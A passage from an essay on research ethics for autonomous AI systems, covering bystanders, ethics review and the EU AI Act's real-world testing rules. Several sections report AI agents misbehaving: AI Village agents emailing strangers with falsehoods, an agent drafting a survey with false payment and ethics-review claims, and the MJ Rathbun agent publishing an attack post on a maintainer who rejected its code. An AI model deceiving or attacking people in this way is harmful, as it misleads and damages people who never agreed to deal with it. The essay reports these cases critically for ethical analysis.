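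Willison's main objection is that the experiment wasted the time of people who had no part in it. He thinks a human should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the time lost was probably small, but that the organisers should have told the agents sooner not to send unsolicited emails. The organisers had already had a warning, because in November AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* had described how the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses, and the majority contained errors or falsehoods. The charity Heifer International, for instance, had declined to use a tool the agents had built, but some later emails said it had validated the tool and was using it. Giving other charities false information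 about Heifer is worse than wasting their time.

It is unclear whether any of this was research. The organisers watch how the agents behave and publish their findings, which sounds like a search for general knowledge. But they also describe themselves as a charity that helps the world make sense of AI, which sounds more like a demonstration. The answer matters in practice only if a federal agency supports the project.

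If the rule did apply, the recipients would have a better claim to be subjects than Herzberg. The agents contacted them directly, and the organisers' instruction made success depend on how they felt about being contacted. The narrow reading is no more convincing here than for the agent that bargained with shop owners, because kindness, like bargaining, depends on how the other person responds.

AI Village now offers researchers more than a year of transcripts. A university team could use them to study how people respond to unsolicited emails from AI. As with other work in which one group produces the data and another studies it, perhaps no ethics committee would ever consider the emails themselves.

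The project has also let agents do their own research. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how the organisers asked a group of agents to design and run an experiment on people. One agent drafted a survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board that did not exist, but never sent it. The organisers stepped in because the agents' plans might have misled participants about money, confidentiality and ethics approval. The agents then recruited 39 people for a simpler survey about trust in AI recommendations, but mistakenly left out the part that would have made it an experiment. These people chose to answer, so they were not bystanders. The episode matters because a promise of ethics review is one of the few signs by which an ordinary person can recognise a responsible study, and an agent can easily make that promise when there has been no review.

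An agent's messages can do more damage than an unwanted compliment. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires human involvement in new contributions, and that he had reserved this task for beginners to learn from. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's website, naming him and accusing him of "gatekeeping". About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. This is a rough estimate by the person attacked, but it suggests that the post affected his reputation.

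The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator reported supervising it very little, and usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when it relayed comments from other people. The instructions that set the agent's personality included a direction not to back down when it was right, but no direction to attack anyone.

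How far the agent acted alone is uncertain. Shambaugh found that it had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the post eight hours in, which fits a program running unattended. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote or prompted it while posing as an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical, and warns that people have often passed off human activity as the work of agents.

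Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference whether the operator ordered the post, because easy, untraceable attacks are dangerous either way. That is right for him as the target, but the answer matters for deciding what kind of gap this is. If the operator ordered the post, a person chose to harm Shambaugh and used a program to do it, which is roughly the situation defamation law was written for. If the operator did not order it, nobody chose him as a target.

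The research rules would not have helped him in either case. The operator was apparently a private individual with no institutional backing. "Social experiment" here seems to mean little more than trying something to see what happens, and the operator was observing the agent. Agents with even less claim to be part of a study are now writing to strangers. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) reprints a message he received from a program that introduced itself as an autonomous instance of Claude. Someone had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Unlike the Reddit researchers' accounts, it disclosed at once that it was an AI, but Schneier, like Pike, had not agreed to hear from it.

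### Which gaps are specific to autonomy

In the table, "yes" means that the gap would leave the people in question outside the Common Rule even if the other gaps were closed.

| Case and people affected | Institution not bound | Not research | Not "about" the person | Effect too remote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton-Radboud emails: people who run websites | No | No | Yes, on the board's view | No |
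| Uber's test car: pedestrians | Yes | Probably not a gap | Probably | No |
| Robotaxis in service: other road users | Yes | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| Facebook's experiment: users | Yes | No | No | No |
| Facebook's experiment: friends whose posts it hid | Yes | No | Probably | No |
| ChatGPT trial: users | Yes | Disputed | No | No |
| AI Village emails: recipients | Yes, without federal support | Disputed | Disputed | No |
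| MJ Rathbun's post: Shambaugh | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |

The gap in the rules about long-range effects matters least here, because most of these people met the system directly while somebody was running it. It could still matter for robotaxis. A committee that reviewed an early road test might have had to ignore what thousands of finished cars would later do near school buses, because that would be a long-range effect of applying what the engineers had learned.

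All four gaps are older than autonomous systems. Companies could experiment on their customers with their own money long before they used AI, and the line between research and ordinary business goes back to the Belmont commissioners. Secret shoppers have always dealt with people to learn about shops. Bystanders are not a new concern in research ethics either. The women who caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study had never enrolled in it, and its researchers were not studying them.

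Autonomy makes the gap left by the word "about" in the definition of a human subject much wider. Developers can test a drill in a workshop, but they eventually have to test an autonomous system in the surroundings where it will act. Those surroundings are full of people, so more realistic tests involve more bystanders.

It also creates a problem beyond the four gaps, because the person who starts the system may not know whom it will affect or how. The Princeton team wrote its emails and set the rules for choosing recipients in advance, so its review board could have examined both. No committee could have reviewed the email to Pike or the post about Shambaugh beforehand, because in each case an agent wrote it while already working toward a broader goal. The legal tests depend on what an investigator wants to learn and from whom, and Rathbun's operator could truthfully have said that the plan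 was to fix bugs.

AI Village's organisers have responded by removing some of the agents' autonomy. Agents must now get the organisers' approval for each message they send to a stranger, and the organisers approve it only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. This is feasible for about 15 agents that send a few emails, but nobody can approve every turn that 2,900 robotaxis make.

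## What is owed to people who are affected but not enrolled

People can have a moral claim on those who run a study even when no research rule protects them. The US government has acknowledged this at least once. According to SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), from 1975 it made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis from men in the Tuskegee study but had not been research subjects themselves. The government owed them something because the study had harmed them, regardless of what its researchers had hoped to learn.

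### Subjects, users, bystanders and the public

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman wrote about such "bystanders" to medical research in a 2005 article. He had been studying gene therapy, in which a modified virus carries genes into a patient's body. The patient may then shed the virus and expose others to it. OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop held by the office that oversees American ethics committees, reports that he defined bystander risk as the prospect of harm to identifiable people or groups, other than the subjects, that results directly from the research activities. The definition excludes harm from the later use of the findings.

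*Third-Party Risks in Research* (Hausman 2007) similarly distinguishes "process-related" from "outcome-related" risks. The research process causes the harm when a volunteer in a vaccine trial infects her flatmate, and the outcome causes it when a genetic study reveals that a volunteer's sister is prone to a disease.

SACHRP prefers the term "non-subjects", because "bystander" suggests someone physically present and some of these risks occur at a distance. This is a fair point about software, but "bystander" can cover people at a distance if we define it by their relation to the system. For example, the coffee wholesaler whose AI agent negotiates prices with shop owners is the user, who chose the agent, sets its goals and can switch it off. A shop owner who gets a message has done none of this, and she is not a research subject either, since the wholesaler only wants to sell coffee. She is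 a bystander because other people's use of a system puts her at risk. Her husband is also a bystander if the agent stores a remark about his illness. Her customers, who may end up paying slightly more for coffee, belong to the general public, because the effect reaches them through the market and nobody could trace it to a particular message.

One could instead widen the definition of a subject. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* concerns trials that assign whole groups, such as villages or hospitals, to different treatments. It defines a subject as an individual whose interests a study's interventions may compromise, including anyone whose surroundings the investigators deliberately change. This would cover the shop owner if a university ran the agent. But the definition still applies only within a study, and calling someone a subject normally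 creates a duty to obtain her consent, which may be impossible. It is clearer to keep subjects separate from other affected people and ask what each group is owed.

Kimmelman's word "identifiable" is more of a problem. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told the workshop that research ethics should consider only identifiable third parties, since concern for everyone else starts to resemble public policy. Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, disagreed. Her position is more convincing, because a participant in an HIV study may infect a casual partner whom the researchers could not have identified. Requiring that people be identifiable in advance would also reward carelessness, because the operator of an agent that picks its own recipients could escape the duty by not finding out whom the agent would contact.

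### Why bystanders have a claim

In one of the workshop's examples, a professor of organisational behaviour studied how restaurant managers respond to a complaint. He wrote to 200 leading restaurants in a city, falsely claiming that a diner had got severe food poisoning while celebrating an anniversary. A committee might count the manager who answered the letter as a subject. A cook who lost his job over it would have a more serious grievance than the manager, but the committee would probably not count him as a subject, because the professor was not trying to learn anything about cooks.

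Resnik and Richard Sharp made the basic argument in 2006. Everyone has a duty to avoid harming others, and people keep that duty when they become researchers. Researchers must therefore address risks to third parties when they can identify and prevent them, as *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* summarises the position. Kimmelman reaches a similar conclusion from the Belmont principles. Respect for persons is a reason to worry about people being exposed to risk involuntarily, beneficence is a reason to weigh the harm to them, and justice is a reason not to concentrate that harm on the disadvantaged. The Belmont commissioners noted that research can affect subjects' families and society at large, though they expected the risks to subjects to carry special weight.

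Hardly anyone rejects this argument outright, but people disagree about how much protection it supports. Shah sees no good moral distinction between a third party and a research participant who has not consented. Hausman goes slightly further and thinks bystanders arguably have at least as strong a claim as subjects, since they have neither information nor a choice. One could reply that researchers owe bystanders only the ordinary care that anyone owes a stranger. A subject entrusts herself to an investigator and follows instructions for the sake of the study, which creates duties to her that researchers do not have to bystanders.

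The special relationship between researchers and a volunteer explains some duties, such as treating her injuries or telling her about new findings, but not the duty to avoid exposing her to pointless danger, which holds whether or not she trusts them. Bystanders are owed that duty too. Because it does not depend on research, it applies to the wholesaler as much as to a university.

### What can replace consent

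Asking for consent warns people of a risk and lets them refuse it. Bystanders often get neither the warning nor the choice, because researchers may not know who they are and some, such as fetuses, cannot consent. Asking can also cause harm, as when seeking consent from the partner of someone in an HIV study would reveal the participant's infection. Hausman concludes that protections other than consent should be stricter for bystanders than for subjects, because bystanders may face risks they do not know about and cannot escape, whereas subjects understand and accept their risks and are partly compensated for them.

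How strictly to limit risk to bystanders became a practical question in 2017, when NIH asked a panel chaired by Shah whether to fund a trial that would deliberately infect healthy volunteers with Zika to help develop a vaccine. The volunteers could agree to the risk to themselves, but nobody knew how long they might remain infectious to sexual partners, and through them to fetuses, in whom Zika can cause severe birth defects. The panel decided that the risk to third parties had to be close to zero, and the trial could not meet this standard. The benefit was also uncertain, because the vaccine's developers did not plan to wait for the results. According to The Hastings Center, the panel thought such a trial might be justifiable in principle, but not at that time. *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018), written by panel members, identifies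 bystander risk and social value as recurring problems that existing oversight handles poorly.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, who served on the panel, later questioned its standard. American rules let a committee waive consent for subjects if the risk is minimal, so the panel's near-zero limit protects bystanders better than some subjects. Consistency suggests a limit of minimal risk for both groups. She then considered a looser standard from negligence law, which lets people impose risks on strangers without asking if they behave reasonably. What is reasonable depends on the value of the activity, whether a safer alternative exists, and whether the people at risk can protect themselves. She thinks the choice between the two standards depends on whether research risks are special.

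She was discussing physical harm, but the standards can also be applied to the agent. Near-zero risk would rule out most commercial contact with strangers. Minimal risk would allow an honest agent that haggles, since shop owners deal with sales representatives every week. Reasonableness requires more. If the agent can sell coffee without asking about family matters, the wholesaler should stop it from asking, even if the questions seldom hurt anyone. Reasonableness therefore suits deployment best, although it comes from outside research ethics. Using it also removes the need to decide whether the wholesaler is doing research.

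Limiting the risk to each person doesn't limit the total harm, which can grow with the number of people affected. Suppose one message in 10,000 seriously harms someone, for instance by leading an owner to sign a ruinous contract. If the agent writes to 100 owners, there is about a 1% chance that anyone will be seriously harmed. If it writes to 100,000, the expected number of victims is ten. Each owner's risk is the same in both cases, but the wholesaler is almost certain to harm someone in the second. SACHRP recommends that committees review risks to non-subjects only when they exceed minimal risk, which makes sense for a small study but could exempt a very large deployment from review.

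If the people at risk cannot consent, researchers and operators owe them several other things:

- **Social value.** The activity must be worth the risk. The Nuremberg Code already required that an experiment yield "fruitful results for the good of society", as *Solidarity and the ethics of exposing others to risk in medical research* points out.
- **Minimisation.** It is not enough to keep the risk below a limit if a cheap precaution would reduce it further.
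- **Notice.** Shah thinks unusual risks need particular caution, because people do not know to protect themselves. Someone who has never been anywhere with Zika will not suspect that her partner has it.
- **Compensation.** When a precaution fails, the cost should not stay with the person who never agreed to the risk.

In medicine, it is sometimes impossible to notify the people affected without breaching a patient's privacy. An agent that writes to people doesn't have this problem, so its first message should disclose that it is a program, who runs it and how to make it stop. Nobody can consent to that first message, since asking would itself mean contacting them, but the agent can ask before it continues. It cannot ask people it never contacts, such as the husband of a shop owner it writes to. People recorded by a research participant's wearable sensors are in the same position. *Acceptance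 of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* calls them "by-catch" and quotes a participant who feared that a location tracker could create legal trouble for undocumented people travelling with its wearer.

An operator can still be responsible for foreseeable harm even though the agent decided what to write. Lawyers speak of an "intervening cause" when someone else acts between a person's conduct and the harm, which can reduce that person's responsibility. The workshop discussed a similar case, in which a volunteer in an infection trial exercises her right to leave while still contagious. Fernandez Lynch held that the researchers remain responsible for planning for this, because they can foresee it. This reasoning applies more strongly to an agent, which has no right to leave and does nothing unless somebody runs it. An operator might fairly claim to be surprised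 the first time an agent attacks a stranger's reputation, but not after others have reported such attacks.

### The Menlo Report

Computer scientists faced the problem of bystanders before AI agents existed. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. In 2009 researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over a botnet called Torpig for ten days and received the passwords and bank details it was stealing. They were studying malicious software, but the stolen information belonged to people who did not know that the criminals or the researchers had it. The researchers could not have asked for consent in advance. Instead, they committed to minimising harm to the victims and collecting enough information to notify them.

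The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the Belmont Report to research on information and communication technology. It keeps Belmont's three principles and adds respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for actions. Under its principle of respect for persons, researchers should consider people whom the research affects but does not target. Its lead authors, David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally, and their colleagues argued for shifting attention from research with human subjects to research that may harm humans.

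That shift removes the dispute over the words "about whom". If a university lab tests how well its agent bargains, reviewers no longer have to decide whether a shop owner's reply is about her or about coffee. They ask whether she could lose money, time or privacy, and she plainly could. The same question applies to the cook in the restaurant study.

People can also be wronged without being harmed. Suppose the agent invents a sick child to win sympathy, and the owner accepts a price that she would have accepted anyway. She has lost nothing, but the agent's operator has still wronged her by deceiving her. The Menlo Report can address this through respect for persons, but a reviewer who looked only for harm would miss it. The test also needs a threshold, because almost any study might inconvenience somebody. And the Menlo Report is guidance for researchers, so the wholesaler could ignore it.

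### New technology as a social experiment

Another approach drops the distinction between research and ordinary use. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society, whether or not anyone intends to learn from it. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. He quotes a European expert group that worried in 2007 about citizens becoming subjects "in experiments which are not called by name".

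The argument starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. Some effects will always be surprising, even if prediction improves, so van de Poel recommends introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and correcting it.

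To work out when such an experiment is acceptable, van de Poel sorted the requirements of the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule under the four principles of bioethics. Nearly all of them fitted, apart from some that only specified who was responsible. That fit is weak evidence that the principles are complete, because they are broad enough to accommodate most things. The exercise is more useful for adapting medical requirements to technology. Where a requirement made no sense for technology, van de Poel asked what it was for and looked for another way to achieve that. For example, medical researchers must weigh risks against benefits, but nobody can calculate that balance for a technology with unknown effects, so van de Poel instead required that social benefits be reasonable to expect.

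The result is a set of sixteen conditions. The table combines some of them and applies them to the wholesaler's agent.

| Principle | Condition | What it could mean for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | Learn what you can by other means first | Test it on paid volunteers who know they are bargaining with a program |
| | Monitor the effects and protect privacy | Check a sample of conversations and delete remarks about health |
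| | Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Give a named employee the power to halt every conversation at once |
| | Contain risks and scale up deliberately | Write to 20 owners, review the results, then write to 200 |
| | Avoid lock-in and preserve resilience | Keep sales staff, so that shops can still order if the agent fails |
| Beneficence | Expect some social benefit | Show that shops may gain, for instance from faster or cheaper orders |
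| | Distribute responsibilities clearly | Agree with the developer who will fix faults and answer complaints |
| Autonomy | Inform the people affected | Disclose in the first message that the sender is an AI |
| | Obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body | No obvious body exists |
| | Let people influence the experiment and withdraw | Act on complaints and never write again to an owner who says "stop" |
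| Justice | Protect vulnerable people and share risks and benefits fairly | Check whether owners with poor English get worse prices |
| | Make harm reversible or compensate for it | Cancel contracts won by false statements and refund the difference |

A medium-sized company could do most of this, and a cautious one would do much of it anyway. Van de Poel treats the conditions as *prima facie* duties and warns against using them as a checklist. A wholesaler with 30 customers might reasonably skip the trial with volunteers if it telephoned each customer first.

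Van de Poel defends the demand for social benefit against the objection that it is too strict for commerce, where we normally let companies sell useless things as long as they hurt nobody. He argues that a new technology always carries a possibility of unknown harm, and that people may impose this on others only if some good is likely to come of it. His argument is sound for an agent that writes to strangers, but less convincing for a program that a company tries only on its own accounts, because the company bears most of the risk itself.

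Democratic approval is the hardest condition to meet. In *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, Steel (2026) argues that it can be met without setting up a new body. Citizens of a democratic state control its research laws through their representatives, so a researcher who obeys those laws already has the community's permission. Consulting local people can improve a study but is seldom needed to authorise it.

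Steel's argument works well for medical trials, which legislators have debated and regulated for decades, but poorly for a technology that is only a few years old. Laws on fraud and unsolicited email apply to the wholesaler, and obeying them gives it some permission. But if a legislature has never considered agents that choose their own recipients and arguments, the absence of a law against them is hardly approval. Steel allows that direct engagement adds more where democratic institutions work poorly, and a long delay in making law is a good example of that. The wholesaler could at least ask a shop owners' trade association what its members would tolerate.

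### Whether the word "experiment" becomes empty

Critics can object that if every new product is an experiment on society, the word "experiment" no longer distinguishes one product from another. Van de Poel tries to prevent this by excluding technologies that people already know well, such as a new bridge of a familiar design. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a university textbook chapter, holds that even a new bridge is experimental to some degree. It also argues that if medical experiments need strict ethical controls, so do technological ones. If both claims are true, even a bridge of a familiar design would need controls similar to those for a clinical trial.

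Treating technologies as more or less experimental works as long as the duties also vary by degree. The footbridge needs an inspection, while an agent that nobody has tried on strangers needs a gradual rollout and close monitoring. It is harder to say when a technology stops being experimental. Van de Poel observes that after more than fifty years of nuclear power, people still have little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. AI agents pose the opposite problem, because the technology changes faster than people can gain experience with it. A year of polite messages from one model is limited evidence of how its successor will behave, even if the wholesaler changes nothing else.

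An experiment also differs from a gamble, because an experimenter sets things up to learn from them, while a company may release an agent and never look at what it does. Van de Poel accepts this distinction and wants to turn unplanned experiments into deliberate, responsible ones, so calling a release an "experiment" is partly a recommendation. Nearly all of the conditions would still apply without the word, because the duties arise from uncertain effects on people who did not choose them.

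### Who may refuse

Requiring everyone affected to consent would give each person a veto. Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as social experimentation in a 1983 textbook, tried to avoid this by letting a group consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel finds this proposal unclear. If the group must be unanimous, a single member can still block a project that would benefit everyone else. If a majority is enough, the minority has not consented.

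Steel shows that a universal right to refuse risks is incoherent. Suppose that driving to work slightly endangers pedestrians, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that your floor will collapse on the neighbour below. You have to do one or the other, so the pedestrians and the neighbour cannot both have a veto. Refusing a study can also shift risk to other people. For example, cancelling an infection trial protects bystanders but may delay a vaccine for people who need it.

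This argument rules out a veto over the whole activity, but not a right to be left out of it. When a shop owner tells the agent to stop, the wholesaler can carry on with the other 999. Her refusal does them no harm, so there is no good reason to ignore it. A pedestrian can avoid a road test only by staying off the street, so she has to rely more on other protections. How much control people are owed therefore depends largely on how much their refusal would burden others.

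Some risks may be serious enough that one person's refusal should count even when respecting it has serious drawbacks. The philosopher Jonathan Herington suggested to the workshop that people might have a veto over matters of bodily autonomy, personal conscience and equal citizenship. A price negotiation involves none of these, but an agent that pressed a stranger to reveal her religion or how she voted might intrude on them.

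### Whether people object to experiments as such

Van de Poel's proposal could also backfire if people dislike experiments more than untested policies. Companies would then have a reason to release products to everyone without measuring the effects. Michelle Meyer had named this inconsistency in people's judgments the "A/B illusion". She and her colleagues tested for it in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), which reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants on nine topics, including health care, poverty and the design of autonomous vehicles.

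In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Some participants read that the director printed safety precautions on the doctors' badges, others that the director hung them on posters, and others that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to find out which saved more lives. Participants rated the decision on a five-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Many rated the experiment inappropriate, even though people considered it appropriate to introduce either method for everyone without testing it. Education and scientific literacy made no difference to the size of the effect. Some participants seemed to think that treating half the patients differently required consent but a policy covering all of them did not, though no single explanation accounted for the results.

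Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied in the same year that averages could produce this pattern even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose half of the participants give the badges 5 and the posters 3, and the other half do the reverse, so each method averages 4. If everyone gives the experiment the score of the method they like less, it averages 3. That is below both methods, even though each person objects only to a method and not to the testing. Mislavsky and colleagues had found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than its worst condition.

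Researchers can decide between these accounts by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment. Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues did so in 2020, in five studies with 1,955 participants, and found that people often disapproved of an experiment while approving of both policies in it. The arithmetic that Mislavsky and colleagues describe may explain part of the original effect, but it does not explain these individual judgements, which show that at least some people object to testing by random assignment.

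Such surveys measure what people object to, which may differ from what anyone owes them. A comparison cannot excuse using a version that would be wrong to use on everyone, as with OkCupid's false scores. Lying to shop owners wrongs them even if the wholesaler is comparing the lying agent with an honest one. But if the wholesaler is going to use an agent of uncertain quality on thousands of people, it should first try the agent on a few of them and measure the results, as part of what it owes the rest.

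## Whether ethics review can be extended to autonomous systems

A wholesaler that tests its agent on 20 shops before using it to email 2,000 still judges its own results, and it profits from finding them good enough. Ethics review gives that judgement to people with no stake in the project. It currently does not cover most autonomous systems because the rules do not bind the institution, the activity is not research, the information is not "about" the people affected, or the harm is too remote for a committee to weigh. A committee also cannot examine an email that an agent has not yet written.

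Proposals to extend review would work through universities, funders, conferences, companies or regulators, and each would close different gaps.

### A wider remit for existing committees

The most direct proposal is to widen what existing ethics committees review. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) argues for this, drawing on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions and on eight expert interviews. It distinguishes harm to people during a study, which is all that committees traditionally consider, from failures of research integrity and from the effects of the research on society.

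The institute wants committees to ask AI researchers for a statement of their work's likely effects on society, and to recruit members from several disciplines and from the groups a system will affect. Committees would review risky projects more than once, such as when researchers collect their data and again before they publish. Institutions would pay for the extra work, whereas members now do much of their committee work unpaid.

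If a university lab tested the negotiating agent under this scheme, the committee would review the plan even if it decided the shop owners were not human subjects. After 20 negotiations, the committee could read the transcripts, see that the agent had asked an owner about her husband's illness, and require a change before the next 200. Repeated review suits agents particularly well because the transcripts show things that nobody could have put in the plan.

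A university can decide on its own authority to review the long-range effects of research, but an American committee applying the Common Rule is not allowed to weigh them. Shaw, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health*, cite an analysis suggesting that current frameworks may prevent committees from dealing with harm to groups. The university would therefore need a second procedure with its own criteria, or the government would have to change the rule. Asking researchers to state how their work could be misused is a mild form of such review, because it makes them consider the risk without giving anyone a veto over the findings.

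A wider remit for ethics review would close the gaps left by the word "about" and by remote effects, at least in universities, but it would still not cover the wholesaler.

### Review as a condition of funding

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a second procedure of this kind, built at Stanford University. Researchers applying for a grant from the university's AI institute write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the world, and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers receive the grant money only after completing the process.

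The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, whom to involve in planning the research, harmful uses of a beneficial technology, and how well the data represented different people. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

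These results are encouraging, but they are self-reports from researchers whose funding depended on the process, and there was no comparison group. They show that researchers will tolerate this kind of review, which matters because many see ordinary ethics committees as a matter of compliance. It remains unclear from these results whether the review better protected anyone outside the university. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024) draws on five years of running the procedure, so it has at least lasted.

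Much larger funders can do something similar. Under Horizon 2020, the EU's former research programme, every proposal in line for funding went through ethics review, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*. Applicants listed the ethical issues, staff or outside experts screened the proposals, and some of those with serious or complex issues got a fuller assessment. The wording of the questions matters too. Stanford asks about risks directly, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that funders tend to ask about "public benefit" and "societal needs", which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

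Funding review closes the same gaps as a wider remit because the panel does not have to identify a human subject first. It could also deal with the timing problem if the funder paid in instalments and reviewed an agent's transcripts before releasing the next one. But it applies only to projects that the funder pays for, and Uber did not need a grant to test its cars in Tempe.

### Conference checks

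Company researchers often want to present their work at the same conferences as academics, so the organisers can reach researchers whom no university committee covers. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, introduced ethics guidelines in 2021. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that it accepted several papers that year subject to ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. In 2023, ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 papers that reviewers had flagged. FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness and accountability in computing, had 45 flagged papers in 2025, most often because a human-subjects study did not mention ethics committee review. Some authors resolved the issue in their replies to reviewers.

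Such omissions are common. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read all the papers from recent meetings of NeurIPS and AAAI, another large conference, and found that about 9% collected new data from people. About a quarter of those papers reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI). Only 44% at NeurIPS and 3% at AAAI reported consent. Some researchers may have obtained approval or consent without mentioning it, and the language model may have misread some papers, so these figures are a better measure of reporting than of conduct. But such reporting is standard in psychology, and readers of most of these AI papers cannot tell whether anyone outside the team reviewed the study.

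A checklist question about committee approval has the same limits as the committees. McKee notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics checklist treats people who label data as distinct from human subjects, which leaves the dispute over "about whom" unresolved. The Zurich researchers could truthfully have reported that a committee had reviewed their Reddit experiment. By the time a paper reaches a conference, the agent has also already written to the shop owners, so rejection can only deter the next team, and it is unclear how well it does that. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* points out that earlier studies looked at single rounds of review and did not examine whether the flags changed anyone's research.

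Conference checks therefore do not close any of the gaps by themselves. They help enforce duties researchers already have, and they extend some of those duties to companies that want to publish.

### Boards inside companies

A company's own review board can in principle close all four gaps. The company can have the board review product tests as well as research, and consider bystanders as well as users and effects years after release. It can also give the board access to the system's logs, which an outside committee would have to request. The Ada Lovelace Institute finds that company boards are often better resourced than university ones and have done more to consider effects on society.

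It also finds them secretive. Many do not publish their procedures or decisions, and they bind outside experts with strict non-disclosure agreements. The institute's examples of work that corporate labs approved include a Microsoft chatbot that could spread disinformation and a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighurs. University committees have approved bad studies too, but when a board keeps its decisions secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it rejects any proposals.

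McKee adds that commercial interests complicate the relationship between researchers and participants. Companies may ask people who test a new model to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if the agreement permits them to report harm, the legal language may frighten them out of reporting it. A board could forbid confidentiality clauses, but its members work for the company that wants those clauses.

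Like company codes and hired auditors, boards have only as much power as the company gives them, unless a law requires more. Without such a law, a board is most useful in a company that already wants to behave well.

### Consent under the EU AI Act

The EU has made some of this compulsory. Its AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a product is released, but according to the text archived by ETO AGORA, the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. *Article 60* sets conditions for such tests when the system is "high-risk", a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing.

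Suppose a company wants to try out an agent that ranks job applicants at three employers before putting it on sale. The main conditions are these:

- The company sends a testing plan to the national regulator, which must approve it. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- It registers the test and finishes within six months, or within a year if it notifies the regulator and explains why it needs longer.
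- The applicants give informed consent. They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and may have their data deleted.
- Qualified people with the authority to intervene oversee the test, and the employers must be able to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions.
- The company reports serious incidents and suspends the test if it cannot fix the problem at once. It is liable for damage under ordinary liability law.

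Article 61 of the EU AI Act lists what participants must be told before they agree to a test, including its purpose, how long it will last and how to get a decision reversed. The list covers the "possible inconvenience" of taking part but not the risks, which is an odd omission for a test of a high-risk system. American research rules require investigators to disclose foreseeable risks.

As an exception, law enforcement may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that neither the test nor its outcome has any negative effect on the subjects and their data are deleted afterwards. Read literally, this means that police who test a face-recognition system on a crowd may not use a match against anyone in it. People in the crowd would find it hard to check whether the police comply, since the register entries for these tests are not public.

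These articles close the gap for institutions because they bind private companies, and they apply whether the company wants general knowledge or only a better product. But they define a subject as a person who "participates" in the test. A job applicant whom the agent ranks fits that definition, but a former colleague whose name the agent finds in her files probably does not. Most of the agents that have troubled strangers so far fall outside the articles, because writing thank-you emails and haggling over coffee are not on the high-risk list. Approval by a market regulator is also not the same as ethics review. Article 60 preserves any ethics review that other laws require but does not add any.

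Road tests come under the newer Article 60a. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it in July 2026 to cover AI in vehicles, aircraft and machinery, and also extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests of these systems. A state that allows them must require a testing plan agreed with an authority, competent oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements are close to what American investigators recommended after the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Article 60a sensibly drops the requirement that decisions be reversible, since a collision cannot be reversed. It keeps the requirement of consent, but only for subjects. If pedestrians counted as subjects, no car could be tested on a public street, so authorities will presumably define "subject" narrowly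 and protect pedestrians through the testing plan instead.

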